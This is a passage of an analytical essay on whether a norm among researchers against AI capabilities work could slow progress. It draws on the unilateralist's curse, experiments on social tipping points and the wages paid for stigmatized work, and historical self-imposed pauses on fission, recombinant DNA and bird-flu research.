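- Each member allows for being the most optimistic one, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate. In one worked case, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two members should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and four only if they estimate it at more than 1.
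- Members keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go.

A social norm of restraint is closest to the last of these. If only those able to carry out a project may vote on it, the vote leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought it harmful. A vote among frontier AI companies, for example, would exclude most of the researchers who had refused to join them.

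The same mathematics applies when any one person can block something good. If each of 20 gatekeepers had an independent 5% chance of vetoing a useful project, they would block it 64% of the time. A norm that let any single critic make a project disreputable could stop useful projects in the same way.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, since dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were probably too deferential for other reasons, so some extra boldness helped. That argument for boldness is weaker now that science rewards originality.

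Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests are there to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. This seems right for a step that nobody can undo, such as releasing a dangerous model's parameters for anyone to copy. A norm against acting alone adds less where later checks can stop a mistake.

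### How much a partial refusal would slow research

Much capabilities research is cumulative, and no single laboratory does all of it, so a norm that persuades only some people could still slow it. For a rough estimate, suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the number of equally able researchers raised to the power 0.4. The exponent is an assumption. An exponent below 1 means each additional researcher adds less than the one before, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work or share a limited number of chips.

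If 10% of the researchers leave, the speed of progress falls to 0.9^0.4, or about 96% of what it was. Progress that would have taken ten years takes about five months longer. If the companies replace half of those who leave with equally good people, the workforce shrinks by 5% and progress slows by about 2%. To halve the speed of progress, about 82% of researchers would have to leave without being replaced.

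Other exponents give quite different results:

| Share of researchers lost | Slowdown with exponent 0.2 | Slowdown with exponent 0.4 | Slowdown with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| 50% | 13% | 24% | 38% |

Who leaves also matters a great deal. If the departing 10% had been doing 30% of the useful work, then with an exponent of 0.4 their departure would slow progress by about 13% instead of 4%, until the companies found equally good replacements. If the leavers were mostly beginners who did half as much as the average researcher, the slowdown would be about 2%. Persuading a few hundred exceptional people might therefore achieve more than persuading thousands of students, though companies would also pay the most to keep those people.

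AI systems already do some of the research, which could make refusals less effective. If AI supplied 80% of the research labour and could replace people freely, losing 10% of the human researchers would remove only 2% of total research labour and slow progress by about 0.8%. But AI systems may still need people to choose the problems and check the results. If losing 10% of those people also left 10% of the AI labour idle, the slowdown would again be about 4%.

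## Experiments on norm change and on work seen as immoral

A norm against capabilities research would slow the field only if some people stopped and others followed, colleagues penalized those who carried on, and companies found those who left hard to replace. Experimenters have tested each of these steps separately, mostly on students playing games for small sums of money.

### How large a minority has to be

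*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and showed each pair a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who pushed a different one.

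In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of members, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, they made up 25% to 31%, and the new name spread to at least 72% of players. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the share needed rises if people remember more past rounds, though it stays well below half. The new name was also as good as the old one, so players' only reason to resist it was the wish to match their partners. A capabilities researcher who stops loses a job even if every colleague stops too. The minority would therefore probably have to be larger in AI, unless many other researchers already privately agreed with it.

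### When nobody wants to go first

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, made it costly to depart from a norm. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and every group settled on it. Then one player after another began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by changing. Players whose colours didn't match paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first to change paid the most.

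Let b be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p the largest possible penalty. A player who expects to have no influence on others does better by changing once the share who have changed passes 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p. If b is 40% of p, this tipping point is 30%. If b is only 14% of p, it is 43%. Six groups played each version of the game:

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
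| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High gain from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early changers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

All the players knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they could work out that most people had come to prefer green, but in the basic version they still stayed with blue. Players who could set the penalty tended to raise it, especially after losing money in a mismatch. The nonbinding poll gave everyone a reason to expect change at the same moment. Faster news seems to have discouraged people who might have gone first, because they quickly saw that most others were sticking with blue.

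If AI researchers are in a similar position, a well-publicized vote on whether they want to stop might achieve more than separate resignations. The players who switched first were unusually willing to take risks and to be different, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

The comparison is limited because every player in the experiment eventually gained from the change. If researchers disagreed about the danger from AI, a poll would only reveal the disagreement. The experiment also somewhat supports the worry that a norm against capabilities research could outlast the reasons for it, as the blue norm did.

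### Views that people wrongly think are rare

Kuran's theory of hidden opinions implies that people may conform to a rule most of them privately reject. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found such a case in Riyadh. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in sessions of about 30, each drawn from one part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

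The experimenters told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who were told the number chose the service, compared with 23% of those who weren't. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. About 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The number who had such a job showed no statistically significant rise, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The follow-up also lost 24% of the men.

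In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work at home and a better-paid version of it outside the home. When the company mentioned how many young married men supported women's work, 33% chose the outside job, compared with 18% when it did not. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a Riyadh university, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate this support.

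If AI researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their worry about the pace of progress, publishing accurate figures might make them more willing to turn down a project. Bursztyn and colleagues found by far the largest misperceptions among people who rarely discussed women's work with friends, so ordinary conversation about this worry in the laboratory might also help.

Publishing a survey of researchers' views would strengthen a norm against AI capabilities research only if worry about that research were both common and underestimated. If researchers thought that 60% of their colleagues wanted a slowdown and the survey found 35%, publishing the result would weaken the norm. *Social norm change*, an overview of a journal issue on the subject, notes that attempts to change behaviour through norms can backfire.

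The Saudi experiment also loosened a restriction. Families could earn more by taking advantage of this, whereas a researcher who acted on a hidden worry about AI would usually earn less.

### Whether bystanders punish

A colleague who disapproves of someone's capabilities research is usually a bystander, with no more personal stake in it than anyone else. In experiments with Zurich students, published in 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether bystanders will pay to punish.

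In one game, player A had 100 points and could give up to half of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend some of them to punish A, who lost three points for every one that C spent. About 60% of the people playing C punished A for giving less than half. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, so A lost 42 and kept 58. An equal split would have left A with 50, so A still did better by giving nothing. In a further experiment with 92 students, B could punish too. For every ten points that A withheld, A lost about 14 points when B punished and about 6 when an outsider did.

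Bystanders also watched a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could gain 10 points by defecting. When one player defected and the other cooperated, 46% of bystanders punished the defector, and the average punishment was about 10 points, which cancelled the gain. When both players defected, only 21% of bystanders punished, and each defector lost less than 2 points on average. This is discouraging for a new norm against capabilities work, because at the start most AI researchers will still be doing that work, and their colleagues may see little reason to penalize any one of them.

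Some of this punishment may have been envy, since an A who gave nothing was twice as rich as C. Envy can't explain all of it, because the bystander to a mutual defection was richer than both players. But later experiments by Eric Pedersen and others cast doubt on how far the result extends, finding that people mostly don't punish on behalf of strangers except under very specific laboratory conditions (University of Colorado, *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds*, 2018). A norm among researchers might have to rely on easier forms of disapproval, such as not inviting someone to collaborate.

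### What work seen as immoral pays

If enough people refuse a kind of work, employers should have to pay more for it, and the people who mind least should end up doing it. Adam Smith explained the high pay of opera singers this way in 1776, when many people thought their profession disreputable. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested both predictions in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether stigma raises a field's costs and causes adverse selection.

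In their model, a worker accepts a job if w − c − θ × I is at least as good as the alternative, where w is the wage, c the effort, I how immoral people consider the job, and θ how much this worker minds doing such work. When people consider a job more immoral, fewer workers accept it at any given wage, so the wage has to rise. The workers who mind such work least (those with a low θ) take the job and gain most from the higher pay.

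Schneider and colleagues first compared wages across Swiss industries, using survey data from 2010 to 2016. They chose a set of industries, and 177 students rated how moral or immoral each one was. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more, after adjustment for age, experience, managerial duties and several other differences. The researchers worried that they had unconsciously picked industries that fitted their theory, so they asked assistants who didn't know the research question to choose a second set. For that set, the premium fell to 7% with students' ratings and 9% with ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people.

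These figures do not prove that stigma caused the higher wages. Credit companies, for example, were rated immoral in both sets, but they may pay well because of long hours or scarce skills. Schneider and colleagues cite a similar pattern in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, which found lower wages in sectors and firms with better environmental ratings, even within the same occupation.

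The laboratory experiments give better evidence about causes. In the first, 240 students in Zurich competed in groups of six for jobs advising a client who had to pick one of ten options. Nine options earned the client a franc, worth about a dollar, and paid for a child's malaria treatment through UNICEF. The tenth gave the client nothing and took one treatment away. Advisers in the neutral job recommended one of the nine good options, while those in the harmful job recommended the tenth and assured the client that it would save the most children. Everyone in a group could see the others' photographs and who had taken the work.

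Wages in the neutral market settled near 2.90 francs. Wages in the harmful market averaged about 2.60 francs more, and the gap grew over 15 rounds even though those who refused the work could see others earning well. The computer-simulated employers also hired about 1.2 fewer units of work per round for the harmful job. So stigma in this market both raised wages and reduced the amount of work done.

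### Who accepts it

Before the market opened, the students played a game in which they could earn more by lying at someone else's expense. Those who lied for gain later asked for the harmful job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the rest. The two groups behaved alike when the job was neutral. The adverse selection was moderate, since people who had lied made up 27.5% of the participants and, based on the employment rates, about 37% of those hired to do harm.

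In a second experiment with 354 students, Schneider and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the more honest students were just trying to reduce the harm, since refusing might leave a job unfilled. The harmful job now involved sending Americans a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls. Computer workers took any job that people refused, so refusing did not prevent the harm. But anyone who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, so a student who cared only about the outcome should have taken the job and paid.

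Many of the more honest students still stayed away. They asked for the job in 79% of rounds, compared with 97% for those who had lied. Over the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 1.6 times as much as a similar job that moved money to the gun-safety charity. These students seem to have wanted to avoid doing harm themselves, even if the result was worse. If AI researchers react the same way, stigma will drive out some of the people who could have made a frontier AI company's work safer, as Alexander feared.

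How much this matters depends on how the people who still take the job behave. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, students who had not lied paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had. If everyone kept to those rates, the change in who was hired would lower the overall rate only from about 27% to 25%. In fact, people in the harmful job paid for the better outcome about 34% of the time, twice as often as people in the beneficial job. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that higher wages made generosity more affordable, or that people were making up for having taken the job. The result gives some reason to doubt that a stigmatized workforce must behave worse, but it is less reassuring about companies where one reckless executive can overrule many careful employees.

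### From students to highly paid scientists

The students were turning down a few francs at a time, while leading AI researchers can earn more in a day than a participant earned in the whole experiment. In the first experiment, someone who made no wage request was refusing even 50 francs a round, the highest wage anyone could ask for. About a fifth of the students who had not lied refused in every round. That shows real reluctance, but it is weak evidence of how many would refuse a million dollars a year. High pay may even make it easier to act on scruples, since a researcher with large savings can leave without hardship.

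Social pressure was probably weaker in the laboratory than in a profession. Participants rarely recognized one another and, unlike colleagues, would not keep meeting at conferences for decades. Stigma in a profession might therefore affect wages more than the photographs did.

Even a large wage premium might not slow a rich company much. If stigma raised salaries by 15% at a company that spent a fifth of its budget on them, its total costs would rise by 3%. The second experiment, in which employers filled every job at whatever wage it took, may be a better model of a rich company than the first.

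The students' agreement about what was wrong is the hardest thing to carry over to AI research. Only about 12% of those in the second experiment thought it ethical to move money from the gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Many capabilities researchers, by contrast, think their work will cure diseases or make people richer, and some think the danger is negligible. So stigma would select partly for optimism about AI, which a test of lying doesn't measure. An honest researcher who underestimates the danger could stay in the field with a clear conscience and build something catastrophic.

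## Pauses scientists imposed on themselves: fission, recombinant DNA and bird flu

Scientists have sometimes held back their own work when the stakes were high. Nuclear physicists tried and failed to keep their findings about uranium secret in 1939, then succeeded a year later, though they continued their experiments. Molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped trying to make bird flu more contagious in 2012.

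### Fission in 1939: one refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared since the mid-1930s that someone could make a bomb from a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus break up others. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought, correctly, that the versions of the chain reaction he was then considering would not work. In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who dismissed it with the word "Nuts!"

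A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if each split nucleus released enough new neutrons. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. He said that physicists in New York might decide to withhold results on this question and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

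The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr joined them despite his doubts.

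Joliot refused because he believed in open, international science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If someone else published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had also wrongly stated that the Washington group had already announced the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history of the bomb, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives a slightly different reason: one American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. In both versions, Joliot thought that others were not withholding their results, so he lacked the empirical expectation a norm needs, that other people will follow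 it.

On 22 April, his team published an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. At Columbia, Fermi and Szilard had asked the physicist George Pegram to decide whether to publish. He concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the group released its papers.

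Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial experiment that spring. A field this small should have been fairly safe by Bostrom and colleagues' formula, but two competitors can be fierce rivals.

### Fission in 1940: control of the journals

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued to publish. In February 1940, Szilard (1940) asked the editor of the *Physical Review* not to print his paper on uranium until he sent a telegram releasing it. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In April, he asked a government committee for help, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

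Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

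In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Other physicists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. On his own initiative, he proposed to journal editors that they send him papers on fission before printing them, so that his subcommittee could recommend whether to publish each one. The editors agreed to this voluntary arrangement, and within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

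Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the German army was then defeating France. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit also had more authority than Szilard, who had neither a job nor a home when he first wrote to Paris. In return for holding back their papers, Breit told physicists that he expected to publish them eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

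The biggest practical difference was probably that Breit needed a few editors to cooperate instead of every laboratory. Nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. A physicist who disagreed with the policy would have had to find another way to publish, and few had much reason to try once most physicists had moved into war work.

The public knew about the secrecy. TIME reported that there was "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice. The secrecy did not slow American research. Szilard and his friends wanted the United States to study uranium faster, and they lobbied for government money while keeping the results from Germany. The case shows that competing scientists can give up publication for years when they share an enemy, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up the research.

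### The 1974 pause on gene splicing

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and an alarmed instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues for their opinions and postponed that part of the experiment (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991), and he never went back to it.

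No rule had stopped Berg, so this is one of the clearest examples of colleagues' criticism ending an experiment. But his critics mostly knew more than he did about handling germs, and he may have stopped because they convinced him of the danger, not because he feared for his standing. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that in most fields such discussions would have led to pressure to be careful rather than suggestions to stop.

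By 1973, a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. (DNA joined in this way is called recombinant.) Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. He gathered a small committee for a one-day meeting in April 1974. In July, its members published what became known as the Berg letter, which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

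- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria.

The committee asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third type of experiment, which joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who stopped knew roughly when they would discuss starting again.

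Molecular biologists in more than a dozen countries could have broken the pause, and they would have been hard to catch. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US commission on human cloning, reports that nobody is known to have done so. This is limited evidence that everyone complied, since anyone who had secretly done a forbidden experiment would have had good reason not to publish it. But some people clearly gave up work they were already doing. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop his own experiments of the first type and argued for tighter limits in a 16-page reply to the committee, which he copied to hundreds of colleagues.

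When *Nature* printed the letter, it accidentally left out a word. The omission led the British microbiologist Ephraim Anderson to think the committee had banned research he had been doing for years, and he remained a critic.

### How the scientists agreed to start again

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, about 60 of them from outside the United States. The organizers invited 16 journalists on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. They could use tape recorders to prepare their articles but could not broadcast the recordings.

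Accounts of the mood differ. *Money and murder*, an essay published for the fiftieth anniversary, describes researchers as terrified of accidentally creating a disease. Alex Capron, a lawyer who attended, remembers people queuing for a payphone to tell colleagues about the latest advances. He recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work."

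Agreement was already breaking down. James Watson, a member of Berg's committee, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions under discussion. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how an accident might lead to lawsuits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH during the later controversy, writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

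The organizers stayed up that night drafting a statement. In the morning, Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, called for a vote on whether work should resume with suitable safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted yes. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

The statement matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Some precautions were physical, such as special laboratories for riskier work, and others were biological. Brenner promoted using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped, and one group designed a safer virus on paper overnight. A few experiments remained off limits. Scientists could resume most of their work under these precautions, though many laboratories lacked the facilities for the strictest ones.

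Formal rules then replaced disapproval. Within a day of the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH announced fuller guidelines on 23 June 1976 and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. In *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977), Singer told legislators that scientists were taking these precautions although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism. Privately funded researchers also followed the guidelines, although they were not required to. Cook-Deegan thinks biologists complied at first because they feared an accident, and later because they saw that they could lose the public's trust if someone broke the rules.

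### The breach in San Francisco

Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a new plasmid, pBR322, to copy the rat insulin gene. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid in January, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. News of the approval had reached Ullrich through two telephone calls, and he apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with a growth hormone gene.

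At least three groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, and the NIH committee met only four times a year. By early March, the UCSF researchers knew that they had broken the rules. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his department spoke to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. Following the rules delayed the result by less than three months. The laboratory heads announced it on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

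The public found out on 30 September from an article in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the group had worked so fast. It also quoted a Harvard historian as saying that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended entirely on scientists regulating themselves. NIH and the group's university investigated but took no further action.

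The plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, so the breach endangered nobody. But several people knew about it for months and had a reason to keep quiet, because Congress was considering laws to regulate the research. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law. In Axelrod's terms, the field had a norm but a weak metanorm, since colleagues did not punish one another for letting a breach pass.

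Two other cases from the same period suggest how disapproval worked alongside the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard called the dangers "imaginary" and publicly complained about the guidelines, but his staff said he always followed them. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy before his university had ruled on the treatment. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan considered the damage to Cline's reputation the main punishment, and thought nearly all molecular biologists would still recognize his name more than fifteen years later. But Cline had also broken the rules that protect patients, and his colleagues took that more seriously.

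### Whether Asilomar was too narrow or too cautious

On the third day of the meeting, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organization of radical scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that nobody had invited ecologists.

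Other critics object to what the organizers left off the agenda. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how the organizers set aside ethical questions and treated recombinant DNA as a technical problem of laboratory safety. It quotes Berg's worry that the government would impose its own standards if the scientists' recommendations looked self-serving. Peterson notes that fears of gene splicing leading to new biological weapons were fading by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress on banning such weapons. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, so the subject deserved more attention than it got.

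The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. Biologists could test whether a bacterium would survive outside the laboratory, but they had no similar way to settle who should control the technology or profit from it. Stanford was seeking a patent on gene splicing during the pause, and in 1976 Herbert Boyer of UCSF, one of the technique's inventors, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech.

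Some participants came to think they had worried too much. Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations. Later that year, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. None of the disasters discussed at Asilomar had occurred when Fredrickson wrote about it some fifteen years later. He thinks it unfair to judge the meeting by this, because the participants couldn't have known it. Cook-Deegan adds that a rigid law would have been a serious mistake, given how useful the research became.

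This both helps and hinders people who want to slow AI. The biologists relaxed their restrictions as the evidence changed, which makes it seem less likely that a norm would last after the reasons for it are gone. But their experience taught many scientists that raising an alarm can bring years of political trouble over a danger that never appears.

Scientists, historians and others met again at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Their programme included much of what the 1975 organizers had left out, such as biological weapons, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms, according to Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* (2025). The campaign group GMWatch complained that journalists still had to register and identify themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the first meeting's legacy is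 its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. He described a "near-mythic" story in which scientists govern themselves, keep the public's trust and secure the benefits of a technology. The record is less favourable to self-regulation than this story suggests, because the purely voluntary stage lasted only about seven months before a government agency took over.

### Bird flu: from a voluntary pause to a funding ban

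H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether a similar virus could arise in nature. Critics feared that the lab-made viruses might escape or that someone might copy them, and a US advisory board asked journals to leave out important details. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research because they give a germ new or stronger abilities.

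In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more contagious among mammals. They extended it to about a year while governments reviewed their safety rules. In mid-2012, while the pause was still in effect, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories published the findings that had caused the alarm.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from disapproval. The researchers were responding to an international outcry, and no law required them to stop. But the US government funded much of the work and was still deciding on what terms to keep funding it. When the researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, they said that laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, should still wait for that decision.

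Later events point more clearly to funding. In July 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories, a group of scientists publicly called for limits on experiments that could create pandemic germs. Another group soon defended the research. Disapproval from colleagues was now organized and public, but scientists were divided, and the experiments continued. In October, the government suspended new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the suspension in December 2017, once the government had a new system for reviewing proposals, and by early 2019 officials had cleared both Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume. Three years of criticism and lost funding had not made the work disreputable enough for its best-known practitioners to give it up.

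The dispute became much more political after some people blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on a laboratory accident. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to restrict dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a notice from that June about suspending or ending such projects. But Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for a new policy had passed and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky research on viruses. Even a funder can struggle to stop research it pays for if it has not defined which research it wants to stop.

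The government finally released the policy on 28 July 2026. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for some research abroad. Researchers, their institutions and their funders must each attest that a project is not in a banned category, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

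Earlier policies were based on a list of germs, while the new one depends on the possible consequences of an experiment, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Clemson University tells its researchers in *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that an experiment counts as dangerous if it makes a germ worse in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment. This rule covers risky work on germs that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to apply than a list anyone can check, because a researcher may not know before doing an experiment whether it will make a virus more contagious. Some infectious disease experts also fear that the limits will leave the country less prepared for a pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying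 Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

### Why some of the pauses held

| | Who could break it | How others might find out | Plan for resuming | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups with the key result | They would see it in print | Wait until publication seemed harmless | A few weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American authors, if editors let them | They would see it in print | Publish eventually, with original dates | Most of the war |
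| Gene splicing, 1974 | Molecular biologists in many countries | Gossip, or a published result | Meet within months to agree on safeguards | Seven months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A small number of specialized laboratories | Gossip, inspections, or a published result | Wait 60 days, then longer, for new safety rules | One year |

The number of possible defectors explains surprisingly little about whether a pause holds. The fission pact involved the fewest laboratories and failed within weeks, while a much larger and more scattered group of biologists kept to its own pact. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but Joliot's refusal shows that a pause can fail even in a small field if one member expects to lose the race.

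Ease of detection also doesn't explain why one pause failed and the others succeeded. Joliot's paper was easy to detect, but by the time physicists read it, the results were no longer secret. In 1940, editors could stop papers before publication, which was far more useful than noticing them afterwards. Biologists couldn't control their colleagues' laboratory work in the same way, and in the UCSF case a breach stayed hidden from the public for half a year. The 1974 pause seems to have lasted mainly because few people wanted to break it.

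Scientists had less reason to break the pause because they expected to resume soon and more safely. Cook-Deegan compares it to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers hold their positions for a few laps, and thinks that scientists would have resisted a permanent limit much more strongly. In 1939, Szilard asked Joliot to delay publication until the results seemed harmless, but he could offer no date or safeguard. Limits that scientists mean to last, such as those on human cloning, have to work without the expectation that research will soon resume.

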